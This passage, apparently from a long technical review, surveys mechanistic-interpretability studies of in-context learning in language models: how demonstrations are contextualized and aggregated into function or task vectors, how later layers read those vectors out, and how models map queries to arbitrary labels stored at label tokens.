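Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, found that Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, combines demonstrations in two stages. In the first stage, contextualization, the representation of each demonstration picks up information from earlier demonstrations in the lower layers. In the second, aggregation, attention heads at the last token gather these representations in the middle and upper layers.

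The five tasks were copying a word, capitalising it, putting a verb into the past tense, naming a country's capital, and naming an athlete's sport. With ten demonstrations, the model got 88 to 100 per cent of answers right. In each prompt, a tab separated each input from its output and a line break separated the demonstrations, so the last token was the tab after the query.

To find out which positions had to pass information to which, Bakalova and colleagues cut the links between them. They made a corrupted prompt with the same separators but random words for all the inputs and outputs. To cut the link from position A to position B, they replaced A's keys and values with those from the corrupted prompt for B only, in every layer and head. Other positions still read A's original keys and values, so no other link was cut.

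The simplest hypothesis was that each demonstration works alone. This "parallel" circuit keeps only the links from each input to its own output, from the outputs to the last token, and from the query to the last token. On three tasks it did nearly as well as the whole model, but on the other two it lost about half the accuracy. Adding links between demonstrations recovered most of the loss. These are the accuracies with ten demonstrations:

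| Task | Full model | Parallel circuit | With links between demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 96% | none needed |
| Past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Athlete's sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Country's capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Capitalising | 99% | 55% | 97% |

The added links run from each output to all later outputs for capitalising, but connect only neighbouring inputs and neighbouring outputs for the other three tasks. Bakalova and colleagues chose the links that gave good accuracy on these tasks, so the good fit in Gemma-2 2B is partly a result of selection. But the same links recovered at least 90 per cent of the full accuracy in the versions with 9 and 27 billion parameters, which were not used to choose them.

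The larger models also show that the need for exchange between demonstrations depends on both the task and the model. On the capitals task, the parallel circuit's accuracy rose from 41 per cent in the smallest model to 78 and 80 per cent in the larger ones, while the full models stayed at about 90 per cent. On the capitalising task, the parallel circuit reached only 16 and 34 per cent in the larger models, while the full models reached 100 per cent.

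The information that passes between demonstrations seems fairly general. On the capitals task, changing what earlier outputs passed to later ones significantly hurt performance only when the replacements weren't capitals. The links between inputs likewise carried the fact that the inputs were countries, but which countries didn't matter. This makes sense if a pair is hard to interpret alone. "Table" after "table" could be an example of capitalising or of slightly inexact copying. When Bakalova and colleagues removed the information about the type of output, the model made more copying errors.

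The links from the outputs to the last token carry more specific information, which identifies the task but not the particular words in the demonstrations. Accuracy held up when Bakalova and colleagues replaced the demonstrations on these links with other correct ones. When they used pairs of the right type but with wrong answers, such as France with London, the model failed on four of the five tasks. It kept over 90 per cent of its accuracy on the fifth, matching athletes to their sports. On that task, the model apparently needs only the information that people are paired with sports, and its weights supply the right sport. Heads with high FV scores mostly lay on these links, so they gather much of the task information at the last token.

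An ablation like this shows that a trained model relies on the exchange, but a model trained without the links might find another method. Bakalova and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to fit linear functions from examples, with some of the links missing throughout training. Shallow transformers with only the parallel links did much worse than ones with every link. Restoring the links among inputs and among outputs eliminated the difference. So the exchange is useful even when a network can adapt to its absence, at least for shallow networks on this artificial problem.

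### The last step is close to a weighted sum

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* that a weighted sum describes the gathering at the last token well. Entang Wang, the first author, wrote neither the GPT-2 small study nor the one on opposing heads. The paper shares two authors with *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, so it is more an extension of that work than an independent check. It covers three Gemma-2 models and three Llama models.

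For a prompt *p*, they took the function vector from that prompt alone, by summing the outputs of the FV heads at the last token. To find the contribution of demonstration *i*, they let the last token attend only to that demonstration and the query, and summed the outputs of the same heads again. The claim is then:

```
v(p) ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + ... + wₙvₙ

v(p) = function vector of the whole prompt
vᵢ   = function vector when the last token can attend
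       only to demonstration i and the query
wᵢ   = weight of position i, the same for every prompt in a batch
```

All prompts in the batch share the same weights, so *w₂* has to suit whatever pair of words comes second in any of them. A good fit would be easier to get if each prompt could have its own weights.

In Gemma-2 2B, with three or five demonstrations, the average cosine similarity between the real vector and the sum was at least 0.925 on each of ten tasks, where 1 means the same direction. The sum accounted for at least 87.5 per cent of the variation in the real vectors (*R²* ≥ 0.875). When Wang and colleagues used the sum as a function vector, adding it to prompts without demonstrations, it recovered most of the accuracy that the real vector produced. They reported a recovery of 97 per cent or more in their conference slides.

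The only check on longer prompts was preliminary, with 20 demonstrations, two tasks and two models. The fit was looser, with *R²* between 0.69 and 0.90. Accuracy with the sum was 82 to 112 per cent of accuracy with the real vector, exceeding it in one case.

An attention head's output is a weighted sum by definition, but the result is not trivial, because one fixed set of weights need not fit many prompts. The head's own weights come from a softmax, so a demonstration's share depends on everything else the head could attend to. Removing the other demonstrations changes that share and may also change the attention query, which several layers have computed from the whole prompt.

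Wang and colleagues also compared the fit with two controls. When they scrambled the directions of the *vᵢ* but kept their lengths, the similarity fell to about zero. When they took the *vᵢ* from other prompts for the same task, the similarity often stayed between 0.80 and 0.85, with *R²* between 0.70 and 0.80. Much of the fit therefore comes from a direction that all prompts for a task share. The particular demonstrations explain the rest, a smaller but consistent part.

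Demonstrations can exchange information before their vectors are summed. In the intact model, each *vᵢ* comes from a demonstration whose representation already contains information from earlier ones. Wang and colleagues repeated the fit with attention between demonstrations blocked, and the sum still worked, but the weights changed. On the capitals task with five demonstrations, blocking attention made the weights rise steadily from 0.16 for the first demonstration to 0.31 for the last. In the intact model, the second demonstration had the largest weight, 0.36, and the last had 0.18.

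In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) similarly conjecture that the task vector forms as a linear combination of the demonstrations in the prompt.

### What happens when a demonstration is ambiguous

The weights matter most when some demonstrations say little about the task. Take a prompt with three:

```
walk -> walked
put  -> put
sing -> sang
buy  ->
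```

The right answer is "bought". The first and third demonstrations clearly show the past tense, but the second would fit a copying task equally well. Suppose that each demonstration's vector has just two components, support for the past tense and support for copying. (These numbers are invented, and in Gemma-2 2B the real vectors have 2,304 components.)

```
v₁ (walk, walked) = (1.0, 0.0)
v₂ (put, put)     = (0.4, 0.6)
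v₃ (sing, sang)   = (1.0, 0.0)

equal weights:  ⅓v₁ + ⅓v₂ + ⅓v₃          = (0.80, 0.20)
reweighted:     0.45v₁ + 0.10v₂ + 0.45v₃ = (0.94, 0.06)
```

With equal weights, the past tense has four times as much support as copying. Reweighting raises this to nearly sixteen times without changing any of the three vectors. If two of the three demonstrations were like "put", equal weights would give (0.60, 0.40), and reweighting would matter much more.

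Wang and colleagues tested prompts with about two ambiguous demonstrations for every clear one. The ambiguous ones included verbs like "put", French words spelled the same in English, such as "menu", and Chinese characters that are the same in simplified and traditional script. In past-tense prompts with three clear demonstrations out of ten, the clear ones received 32 per cent of the FV heads' attention when demonstrations couldn't exchange information, and 61 per cent in the intact model. Attention to the third demonstration, which was clear, rose from 9 to 27 per cent, while attention to the two before it stayed at about 5 per cent.

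The fitted weights moved in the same direction. With five demonstrations, of which the second and fourth had clear verbs, the weights in the intact model were 0.21, 0.39, 0.07, 0.50 and −0.01. When every demonstration is clear, the exchange has a much milder effect. It spreads attention more evenly in longer prompts, where the FV heads would otherwise favour the most recent demonstrations.

Even when the demonstrations could not exchange information, the heads attended slightly more to clear ones than to ambiguous ones. To find the cause, Wang and colleagues swapped keys between prompts while keeping the last token's attention query fixed. The difference disappeared when ambiguous demonstrations were given the keys of clear ones, and also when clear demonstrations were given the keys of ambiguous ones. So a demonstration's key reflects how informative the demonstration is, even without information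 from the others.

Bakalova and colleagues had tested how much this exchange matters by making seven of ten past-tense demonstrations ambiguous. The full model still got 95 per cent right. The parallel circuit, which had reached 93 per cent on ordinary past-tense prompts, got only 56 per cent, and most of its errors were copying errors. Adding links between neighbouring inputs and between neighbouring outputs raised its accuracy to 68 per cent, and a larger set of links, including some through the separators, raised it to 90 per cent.

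The exchange might help in two ways. Information from the clear demonstrations could mark the ambiguous ones as past-tense examples, or information from the ambiguous demonstrations could make the clear ones more influential. Bakalova and colleagues tested these explanations separately by replacing the keys and values that the last token reads at one kind of demonstration. Accuracy stayed at 90 per cent when they gave the ambiguous demonstrations keys and values from prompts with only ambiguous verbs, but fell to 46 per cent when they gave the clear demonstrations keys and values from prompts with only clear verbs. The drop favours the second explanation, because the replacements came from demonstrations that were just as clear but had no ambiguous ones in their prompts.

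That patch replaced keys and values together, so it couldn't show whether the clear demonstrations attract more attention or pass on a better signal once attended to. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues took the attention queries and keys from either the intact model or the one without exchange, chose the values independently from either model, and measured how well each resulting function vector worked. The intact queries and keys raised accuracy by at least five percentage points in 146 of 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task, prompt length and arrangement. The intact values did so in 56, and sometimes made the vector worse. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that they don't know why the values help in some cases and hurt in others.

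They also tested whether the preference for clear demonstrations comes from the query or from the demonstrations themselves. They replaced one or the other, kept the rest of the prompt unchanged, and recomputed the last token's attention query. In one example from the slides, function-vector accuracy fell from 52 to 39 per cent with a different query and to 19 per cent with demonstrations from an unrelated task. Most ambiguous tasks followed this pattern. Replacing all the demonstrations changes many more tokens than replacing one query, which could exaggerate the difference. But the number of tokens can't be the whole explanation, because the effect went the other way on the capitalising task.

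The demonstrations used to compute the attention query may not need to show the right task. In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues computed the query from prompts that paired each input with itself, or swapped inputs and outputs. The accuracy of the resulting function vectors was often within a few points of normal. The query may only have to reflect the general subject, such as verbs or countries, for the heads to attend to the useful demonstrations.

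### When the task stays at the label tokens

A sum suits tasks that a single demonstration can nearly identify. "France, Paris" is almost enough to identify the capitals task, and more pairs mainly strengthen the same signal. But when a prompt labels complaints "bar" and compliments "foo", any one demonstration, such as "The waiter was rude -> bar", shows at most half the rule, and a demonstration with the other label has to show the rest.

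*Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Zheng et al., 2024) reports that this difference changes where the model keeps the task. On every task, information from a demonstration first moves to its answer position and forms a "local task vector", which encodes an abstract version of the rule the demonstration shows. In later layers, the local vectors converge into one global vector on some tasks, but not on categorization tasks, where Zheng and colleagues found no global vector that could replace the demonstrations.

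Like this account, Bakalova and colleagues found that each input passes information to its own output. The two accounts differ on the last step, specifically on whether the weights in the sum depend on the query. For capitals, the same weights can serve every query, because "France, Paris" and "Japan, Tokyo" demonstrate the same task whether the query is Peru or Kenya. For the sentence prompt, fixed weights would add evidence for "foo" and "bar" in the same proportions for every query. A later layer might be able to separate the two rules again, so a single vector is possible in principle. A more direct solution is to leave the rules at the label tokens and put most of the weight on demonstrations of the same class as the query.

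Bakalova and colleagues found no sign, in any of their five word tasks, that the model relies on matching demonstrations to the query. They replaced the keys or attention queries used when the last token attends to the demonstrations' outputs with ones from other prompts for the same task, so that attention could no longer favour demonstrations similar to the query. Accuracy on capitals with ten demonstrations was 80 per cent before the change and 81 per cent after, and the other tasks also showed no clear change. They contrast this with earlier work on text classification by Cho and colleagues, who argued that models copy labels from the demonstrations closest in meaning to the query. Gao and Gao likewise describe a circuit for two-class labels in which heads at the end of the prompt match keys at the label tokens by class and copy the values there.

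The additive account is therefore best supported for short, familiar mappings, while the local account fits classification better, especially with arbitrary labels. It is hard to tell where one account stops applying and the other starts, because the teams used different tasks and models. Wang and colleagues tested only simple mappings between words or characters, and their results depend on the procedure used to select the FV heads. They also had no numerical measure of ambiguity for comparing tasks. Bakalova and colleagues studied five tasks in one family of models. They traced information between positions but did not interpret the MLPs or individual heads, and they looked for a small, sufficient circuit, which may not be complete.

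## How is the task vector read out and turned into an answer?

On word tasks, a model's later layers use the task vector to select an operation, such as finding an opposite, and apply it to the query. Experiments in 2023 supported this by moving the vector into prompts without useful demonstrations. They did not show how the later layers use the vector, and newer work has only partly explained it. For tasks with arbitrary labels, the signal that researchers have traced furthest carries the query's class, and attention heads use it to find matching demonstrations.

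### Compressing the demonstrations and applying the result

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that few-shot learning has two stages. The early layers compress the demonstrations, *S*, into a vector *θ* at the last token, and the later layers apply that vector to the query, *x*:

```
θ      = A(S)       early layers
answer = f(x; θ)    later layers
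```

Nothing about a transformer guarantees this split. The early layers can attend to the query, so *θ* might depend on it. The later layers can still attend to the demonstrations, so they might not need *θ*. Hendel and colleagues designed an experiment that rules out both:

1. Run a few-shot prompt with a dummy query ("hot -> cold", "tall -> short", "wet ->") and save the residual stream at the last arrow after layer *L*.
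2. Run the model on the real query alone ("big ->").
3. At layer *L* of this second run, replace the residual stream at the arrow with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish.

If the model now answers "small", the saved vector must have encoded the task, because it was computed without the real query and the second prompt has no demonstrations.

They tested the patch on 18 tasks with one-token answers, in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. It worked best at an intermediate layer, which they chose using separate prompts. The best layer was about the same in three LLaMA models, even though they have 32, 40 and 60 layers. With the patch, the models kept around 80 to 90 per cent of their few-shot accuracy. With the query alone and no patch, their accuracy was 10 to 20 per cent.

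The averages hide large differences between tasks. In GPT-J, the patch gave 72 per cent accuracy on naming capitals, against 80 per cent with demonstrations. It gave 100 per cent on naming the next letter of the alphabet, against 86 per cent with demonstrations, but only 46 per cent on converting letters to lower case, against 100 per cent with demonstrations.

Hendel and colleagues also gave a model demonstrations of one task and patched in the vector for another. When the demonstrations showed how to pick the last item in a list, the model did so 95 per cent of the time without the patch. When they patched in the vector for picking the first item, it picked the first item 78 per cent of the time. So the later layers mostly follow the vector even when they can attend to the demonstrations. They might still use the demonstrations when the two agree.

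### Adding the vector to other prompts

Todd and colleagues ran similar experiments in the same year, but added their function vector to the residual stream instead of replacing the stream. They added it at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J). The table gives average accuracy on six tasks.

| Model | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels + vector | No demonstrations | No demonstrations + vector |
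|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures include only queries the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores. The vector restores much more when the prompt still shows the right format and kind of answer, as prompts with shuffled labels do.

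The vector also works in ordinary sentences. Todd and colleagues added the antonym vector to GPT-J at the end of the prompt "When I think of *x*, I usually", where *x* is a word. The correct antonym appeared in the next five tokens 61.1 per cent of the time with the vector and never without it. With the English–French vector, GPT-J completed 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours" instead of "every day".

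Adding the vector in late layers had a much smaller effect than adding it earlier, so some later layers must be using the vector to compute the answer. If the vector worked by directly raising the logits of certain words, the choice of layer would matter little, because the residual stream carries it to the output from any layer.

Antonyms provide another reason to think so. Suppose that a fixed vector *v* turned every word's representation into that of its opposite:

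```
hot  + v = cold
cold + v = hot

so   2v = 0
```

If adding a fixed vector turned every word into its antonym, adding it twice would give back the original word, so the vector would have to be zero. A function vector for antonyms must therefore work more like an instruction that later layers apply differently to each query.

These results are from 2023, on models that are now old, but researchers still use the method. For example, *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) builds a function vector for understanding negated sentences and applies it to new sentences without demonstrations.

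### Projecting the vector onto the vocabulary

Researchers can inspect a task vector by converting it directly into scores for every token in the vocabulary, skipping the model's remaining layers. When Hendel and colleagues did this in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, the top tokens for French-to-English translation included "English" and "translate", and those for capitals included "capital" and "cities". None of these words appeared in the prompt. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues found that the vector for capitals gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the one for antonyms gave "lesser", "counterpart" and "wrong".

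A task vector can work even when it doesn't decode to meaningful tokens. Hendel and colleagues' French-to-English vector in GPT-J decoded to "other", "name", "the" and "true", yet it raised accuracy from 13 to 66 per cent. Todd and colleagues' English-to-French vector also decoded to nonsense.

A vector can also project to the right tokens without making the model perform the task well. Todd and colleagues constructed new vectors whose projections matched the top 100 tokens of the originals almost exactly. On prompts without demonstrations, the model reached 48.2 per cent accuracy with the original antonym vector and 4.8 per cent with its replacement. The replacement for the capitals vector kept more of the effect, with 58.1 per cent against 83.2 for the original, perhaps because making names of capitals more likely is already much of what the task needs.

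Projecting the task vector onto the vocabulary uses only the matrix that converts the final residual stream into logits. The heads and MLPs between the vector and the output have their own matrices, and can respond strongly to parts of the vector that barely affect the projection's top tokens. For antonyms, those parts seem to produce most of the vector's effect.

### Composing tasks

If function vectors work like instructions, it might be possible to combine them. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for three tasks: copying the first item (Italy), copying the last item (France), and naming the capital of the first item (Rome). They then combined them to get a vector for naming the capital of the last item (Paris):

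```
v(last capital) = v(last copy) + v(first capital) − v(first copy)
```

The subtraction should cancel "first" and leave "last" and "capital". These are GPT-J's accuracies on several tasks of this kind, counting all queries:

| Task on the last item | Ten demonstrations | Its own function vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
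| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

Combining task vectors works well for some tasks and badly for others. On capitals, the combined vector did nearly twice as well as ten demonstrations, so GPT-J could do the task but the demonstrations didn't reliably elicit it. Todd and colleagues suggest that picking a word from a list and transforming it may involve separate mechanisms, which two vectors could trigger at once. This would explain why the method succeeds on some tasks, but not why it fails on translation.

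### A number in six dimensions

The vectors for capitals and antonyms differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what each part of them does. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, chose tasks that differ only in a number. Each prompt demonstrates adding *k* to the input, for some *k* from 1 to 30:

```
12 -> 19
40 -> 47
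25 ->
```

Here *k* is 7 and the answer is 32. In Llama-3-8B-instruct, Hu and colleagues traced most of this ability to three attention heads, two in layer 15 and one in layer 13. Each head has 128 dimensions, but six directions accounted for 97 per cent of the variation between the 30 tasks. When they kept only those six in each head, the resulting function vector was 76 per cent accurate, compared with 79 per cent before.

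They then found that, along suitable directions, the heads' outputs rise and fall as *k* increases, repeating after 2, 5, 10, 25 or 50 steps. Four of the six dimensions, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, encode the units digit of *k*. The other two, with periods of 25 and 50, encode its rough size. One can think of each period as a dial that *k* turns, going all the way round after that many steps:

```
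          dial with period 10    dial with period 50
k = 7            252°                    50°
k = 8            288°                    58°
k = 17           252°                   122°
```

Together, the units and size dimensions of the heads' outputs identify a number. The units dimensions clearly separate 7 from 8 but not 7 from 17, while the size dimensions separate 7 from 17 but hardly distinguish 7 from 8. To check that the model uses this code, Hu and colleagues removed the units dimensions from the heads' outputs, which destroyed the information about the units digit. Keeping only those dimensions preserved it. The same tests gave corresponding results for the size dimensions.

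A head's output is a weighted sum over the earlier tokens, so Hu and colleagues could also trace where the number came from by projecting each token's contribution onto the six dimensions separately. The label tokens contributed most, and each one contributed the difference between its own label and input. This held even when the demonstrations in a prompt added different numbers. When they all added the same number, the strengths of their signals tended to be negatively correlated, which Hu and colleagues interpret as later demonstrations correcting errors from earlier ones. The correlation suggests this but can't establish it.

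This explains how the number reaches the end of the prompt better than it explains how the model adds the number to the query. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies ordinary addition in GPT-J, where the model doesn't have to infer a hidden rule from demonstrations. Heads that carry the two numbers to be added mostly affect later MLPs, and heads that carry the sum mostly depend on earlier MLPs, so the MLPs seem to do much of the adding. MLPs may also add a number inferred from demonstrations, but that would need to be tested separately.

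Other tasks may have similarly compact codes. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* that if a family of tasks varies in only a few respects, the recoverable task information should lie in a low-dimensional subspace. They add that finding such a subspace doesn't recover the full circuit.

### Detecting a task and executing it

In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) broke task vectors into parts without assuming that the tasks involve numbers. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large set. These directions are called features, and many are active only in contexts that a person can describe.

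Applying an autoencoder directly to a task vector in Gemma-1 2B produced more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant, and the reconstructed vector worked less well than the original. One cause is that these task vectors are averages over many prompts, while the autoencoders train on individual activations. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore adjusted the features' weights to make the model do the task without demonstrations, with a penalty that pushed unneeded weights to zero. This removed about 70 per cent of the active features without weakening the vector.

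The remaining features included execution features, which are active just before the model has to complete a task. For example, in the phrase "hot and cold", an antonym feature is active on "and". In few-shot prompts, about 90 per cent of these features' total activation is on the arrows. Adding a single execution feature to a prompt without demonstrations usually helped with one task and had little effect on unrelated ones. The main exceptions were translation tasks, which share a general feature and seem to need a second one to specify the language.

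A search for the features that influence these tasks also found detection features, which activate on the word that completes a task, such as "cold" after "hot". In few-shot prompts, about 97 per cent of their activation is on the demonstrations' outputs. They had their strongest effect in layer 11, one layer before the execution features.

To test whether detection leads to execution, Kharlapenko and colleagues removed each task's main detection feature and measured the effect on its main execution feature. They kept the attention weights fixed, so the heads attended to the same tokens and only the information they moved could change. The execution feature became much weaker on most tasks. The link was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and putting a verb into its "-ing" form.

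A plausible sequence for antonyms is that detection features mark each output as the opposite of its input, attention heads and MLPs use that information to activate an execution feature at the last arrow, and later layers find the opposite of the query. The evidence is strongest for the first two steps. An execution feature causes the model to produce "small" after "big", but this doesn't show how the later layers find "small".

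The circuit is also far from complete. Kharlapenko and colleagues searched only the last eight of the model's 18 layers. They needed about 500 nodes, each a feature at one type of token, to reach an average faithfulness of 0.6, on a scale where the whole model scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0.

### Knowing an answer and producing it

Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, provide evidence that working out an answer and outputting it in the right place and format are separate steps. They worked with six models that take both images and text and five that take only text.

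For each task, two vectors, a readout vector and a context vector, were trained while the model's weights stayed frozen. Both were added to tokens before the first layer. The readout vector was added to the last token of the prompt and to any words that introduce the answer. The context vector was added to most of the remaining tokens, including the question and any image.

They tested each vector alone in Idefics2, an eight-billion-parameter model, on questions about images. Without either vector, the first token of the right answer often ranked first among the task's possible answers, but the model almost never produced it. Adding only the context vector made that token rank first more often but rarely changed the output. The model gave answers when only the readout vector was added, and it performed best with both.

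Most of the readout vector's effect on the last token was the same on every prompt, while the context vector's effect became specific to each prompt from the middle layers on. Ding and colleagues conclude that the readout vector sets the format of the answer and the context vector supplies evidence for which answer to choose. An experiment that measures only the margin between two labels could miss an effect like the readout vector's.

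Ding and colleagues also ran the text-only models on the 18 tasks that Hendel and colleagues had used. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Query alone | 12.5% |
| Function vector | 48.2% |
| Task vector | 75.8% |
| 15 demonstrations | 90.8% |
| Two trained vectors | 91.5% |

The trained vectors have an advantage in this comparison because Ding and colleagues fitted them to the right answers on up to 256 training queries per task. The results show that a frozen model can do the tasks if it gets suitable input, but demonstrations might not create the same two signals. The tests of each vector alone used images, so they are only indirect evidence about text prompts.

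### How the query finds its label

With arbitrary labels, the model also has to connect the query's class to the right label. In Gao and Gao's account, the model stores each example sentence's class alongside its label at the label token, or slot. Reader heads attend from the last arrow to the slots that match the query's class, so they need a signal at the arrow that represents that class.

To find it, Gao and Gao replaced the query with a sentence of the other class, which lowered the margin for the original answer by 1.33 nats in Qwen3-4B. They then ran the original prompt and patched in parts of the changed run at the last arrow. Patching only head 10 in layer 22 and head 26 in layer 23 lowered the margin by 0.53 nats, 40 per cent of the full effect. Patching random pairs of heads from the same layers changed the margin by less than 0.05 nats.

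One might expect these heads to write the same direction that represents the class in the slots, so that the readers could match like with like. In fact the two directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.07. To see how they can still match, take a reader that compares a slot of class A with a slot of class B. Leaving out scaling, normalisation and the encoding of positions, its preference for A is:

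```
(W_Q h)·k_A − (W_Q h)·k_B = h · W_Qᵀ(k_A − k_B)

h         = residual stream at the last arrow
W_Q       = matrix that turns h into the attention query
k_A, k_B  = keys of the two slots
```

The preference depends only on the part of *h* that lies along *W_Qᵀ(k_A − k_B)*. The keys come from the slots through another matrix, *W_K*, so if the slots differ by a class direction *u*, the reader responds to the direction *W_QᵀW_K u*. The two matrices can rotate *u* into something quite different. In a made-up example with two dimensions:

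```
class direction in the slots:    u = (1, 0)
direction the reader responds to:    (0, 1)

h = (1, 0), the same as u:           preference = 0
h = (0, 1), perpendicular to u:      preference = 1
```

The two heads write mostly in directions that the readers in layers 24 to 29 respond to. Gao and Gao computed this direction for each reader and found that the subspace the directions span contains 64 per cent of the energy (squared length) of what the two heads write. A random subspace with the same number of dimensions contains only 4 per cent.

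That shows the weights fit together well, but the model might still use the signal in some other way. Gao and Gao therefore repeated the patch while holding the later attention queries at their original values. This should remove the signal's effect if the signal acts by changing those queries.

| What they held fixed | Effect of the patch on the margin |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.53 nats |
| Attention queries in layers 24–29 | −0.14 |
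| Attention queries in layers 24–35 | −0.04 |
| Attention queries in layers 24–35 and the late MLPs | −0.01 |
| The late MLPs only | −0.66 |

Attention queries in layers 24 to 35 account for 93 per cent of the effect, and those in layers 24 to 29 account for about three quarters. The readers' share is less than 93 per cent because the last six layers mostly contain heads that turn the labels the readers have collected into logits. The patch has a larger effect when the late MLPs can't respond to it, so these MLPs reduce its effect.

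The experiment explains only the part of the query's effect that passes through these two heads. Qwen3-4B is also unusual in concentrating so much of the effect in one pair. In SmolLM3-3B, no pair of heads carries as much as 40 per cent of it, and in Llama-3.2-3B it spans layers 10 to 27. But in all three models, the query has its own code, different from the class direction in the slots, and the readers use that code through their attention queries.

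This readout differs from the one Hendel and colleagues proposed. In their experiment, the later layers could apply the vector with no demonstrations to attend to. Here, the later layers have to attend to the demonstrations, because the query code identifies a class and the labels are stored elsewhere.

### Why a decodable signal may go unused

A signal is decodable if someone can work out the task or class from the model's activations. But later layers use it only if their weights respond to it in a way that affects the answer. Suppose part of the residual stream has two coordinates. The first is 1 for complaints and −1 for compliments, the second is always 0, and later layers respond only to the second. Anyone could read the class from the first coordinate with perfect accuracy, but changing that coordinate would not affect the answer.

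Patching is a better test, but it can also mislead when it changes only one direction. Suppose that an experimenter patches this same model along the diagonal between the two coordinates:

```
complaint:                              ( 1,  0)
compliment:                             (−1,  0)
complaint, with the compliment's value
along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2:           ( 0, −1)
```

The patch moves information from the first coordinate into the second. Later layers now receive −1 where they have always received 0, and the answer may change. If it does, the experimenter would conclude that the model uses the diagonal to represent the class, even though the intact model doesn't use the class at all.

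Research from MATS, an AI safety training programme, shows that patching subspaces can mislead in practice. Its examples come from factual recall and from the indirect-object task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. It also includes a case where the method works because earlier circuit analysis had indicated where to look.

The risk is lower for Hu and colleagues' six dimensions, which capture most of the natural variation in the heads' outputs between tasks. It is lower still for Gao and Gao's query code, because they patched the complete outputs of two heads and showed that the effect nearly disappears when later attention queries can't change in response.

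## How does the model use labels it has never seen paired before?

When a prompt pairs sentences with arbitrary labels like "foo" and "bar", the model matches the query's class to the class stored at the label tokens and copies the corresponding label. Several teams have described roughly this mechanism. Most of what is known about how the model activates this lookup and avoids favouring recent labels comes from Gao and Gao's preprint, and parts of the process remain unexplained.

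### Encode, merge and retrieve

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, described the process in three steps. These are the steps for the sentence prompt, in which "The waiter was rude" has the label "bar" and the query is "I would not go back there":

1. At each arrow, the model builds a representation of the sentence before it.
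2. Attention heads copy this representation from the arrow to the label token that follows. The first "bar" now carries information about a complaint as well as its own identity.
3. At the last arrow, other heads attend to the label tokens whose sentences resemble the query, and copy their labels.

The last two steps work like an induction circuit, except that the match is between similar meanings and not identical tokens.

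Cho and colleagues tested this in four models, mainly the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, on six sentence classification datasets. A simple classifier could recover a sentence's class from the token just before its label. It also worked on the label token, so some of the information had moved there. The heads that moved this information attended just as strongly when the label was wrong, which suggests that they copy the sentence whether or not the label fits.

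To test whether the model needs these steps, they blocked attention between particular positions in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, which got 68.6 per cent of answers right with four demonstrations. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when they blocked a connection in every layer.

| Blocked connection | Change in accuracy | Same number of random connections |
|---|---|---|
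| Demonstration sentence to the token before its label | −30.6 | −1.6 |
| Query sentence to the last token | −28.4 | −0.6 |
| Token before a label to the label (step 2) | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| Labels to the last token (step 3) | −10.2 | −0.1 |
| No demonstrations at all | −17.9 | |

Blocking step 2 lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points, although step 3 is supposed to depend on it. Blocking step 3 lowered accuracy less than removing the demonstrations did. Cho and colleagues conclude that other routes run alongside their circuit. For example, the last arrow can attend to earlier arrows, where the model has worked out an answer for an earlier sentence. The labels in these tests were ordinary words such as "positive", and the model got about half the answers right with no demonstrations. With arbitrary labels, the model would find it harder to answer without the lookup.

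Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, gave GPT-2 large an example in which "love" and "like" had the label "bar", while "eight" and "two" had the label "foo". Yu and Ananiadou projected one head's keys and values at the label tokens onto the vocabulary. The values gave variants of "bar" and "foo". The key at the label after "love" gave "kisses", "love" and "charms", and the key at the label after "two" gave "three", "two" and "twelve", among other words. So this head seemed to choose which label to attend to based on the word before it, and then copy that label.

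They then tested Llama-7B and GPT-J on sentences and found six heads in each model that supported "foo" and six that supported "bar". Zeroing the six heads for the correct label reduced accuracy from 87.6 to 24.4 per cent, averaged over the two models. Zeroing the other six raised it to about 99 per cent.

However, their prompts always had two sentences of one class, then two of the other, then a query of the same class as the last two. A head that just copied the most recent labels would also have given the right answer. The experiment shows that these heads matter, but not whether they match by class or copy recent labels.

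### What a label token stores

Gao and Gao mixed the order of the classes and tested the key and the value separately. In their account, the slots at the label tokens work like the cells of a memory. For the sentence prompt, the memory looks like this:

```
slot           value (the label)    key (class of its sentence)
first "bar"    bar                  complaint
first "foo"    foo                  compliment
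second "bar"   bar                  complaint
second "foo"   foo                  compliment

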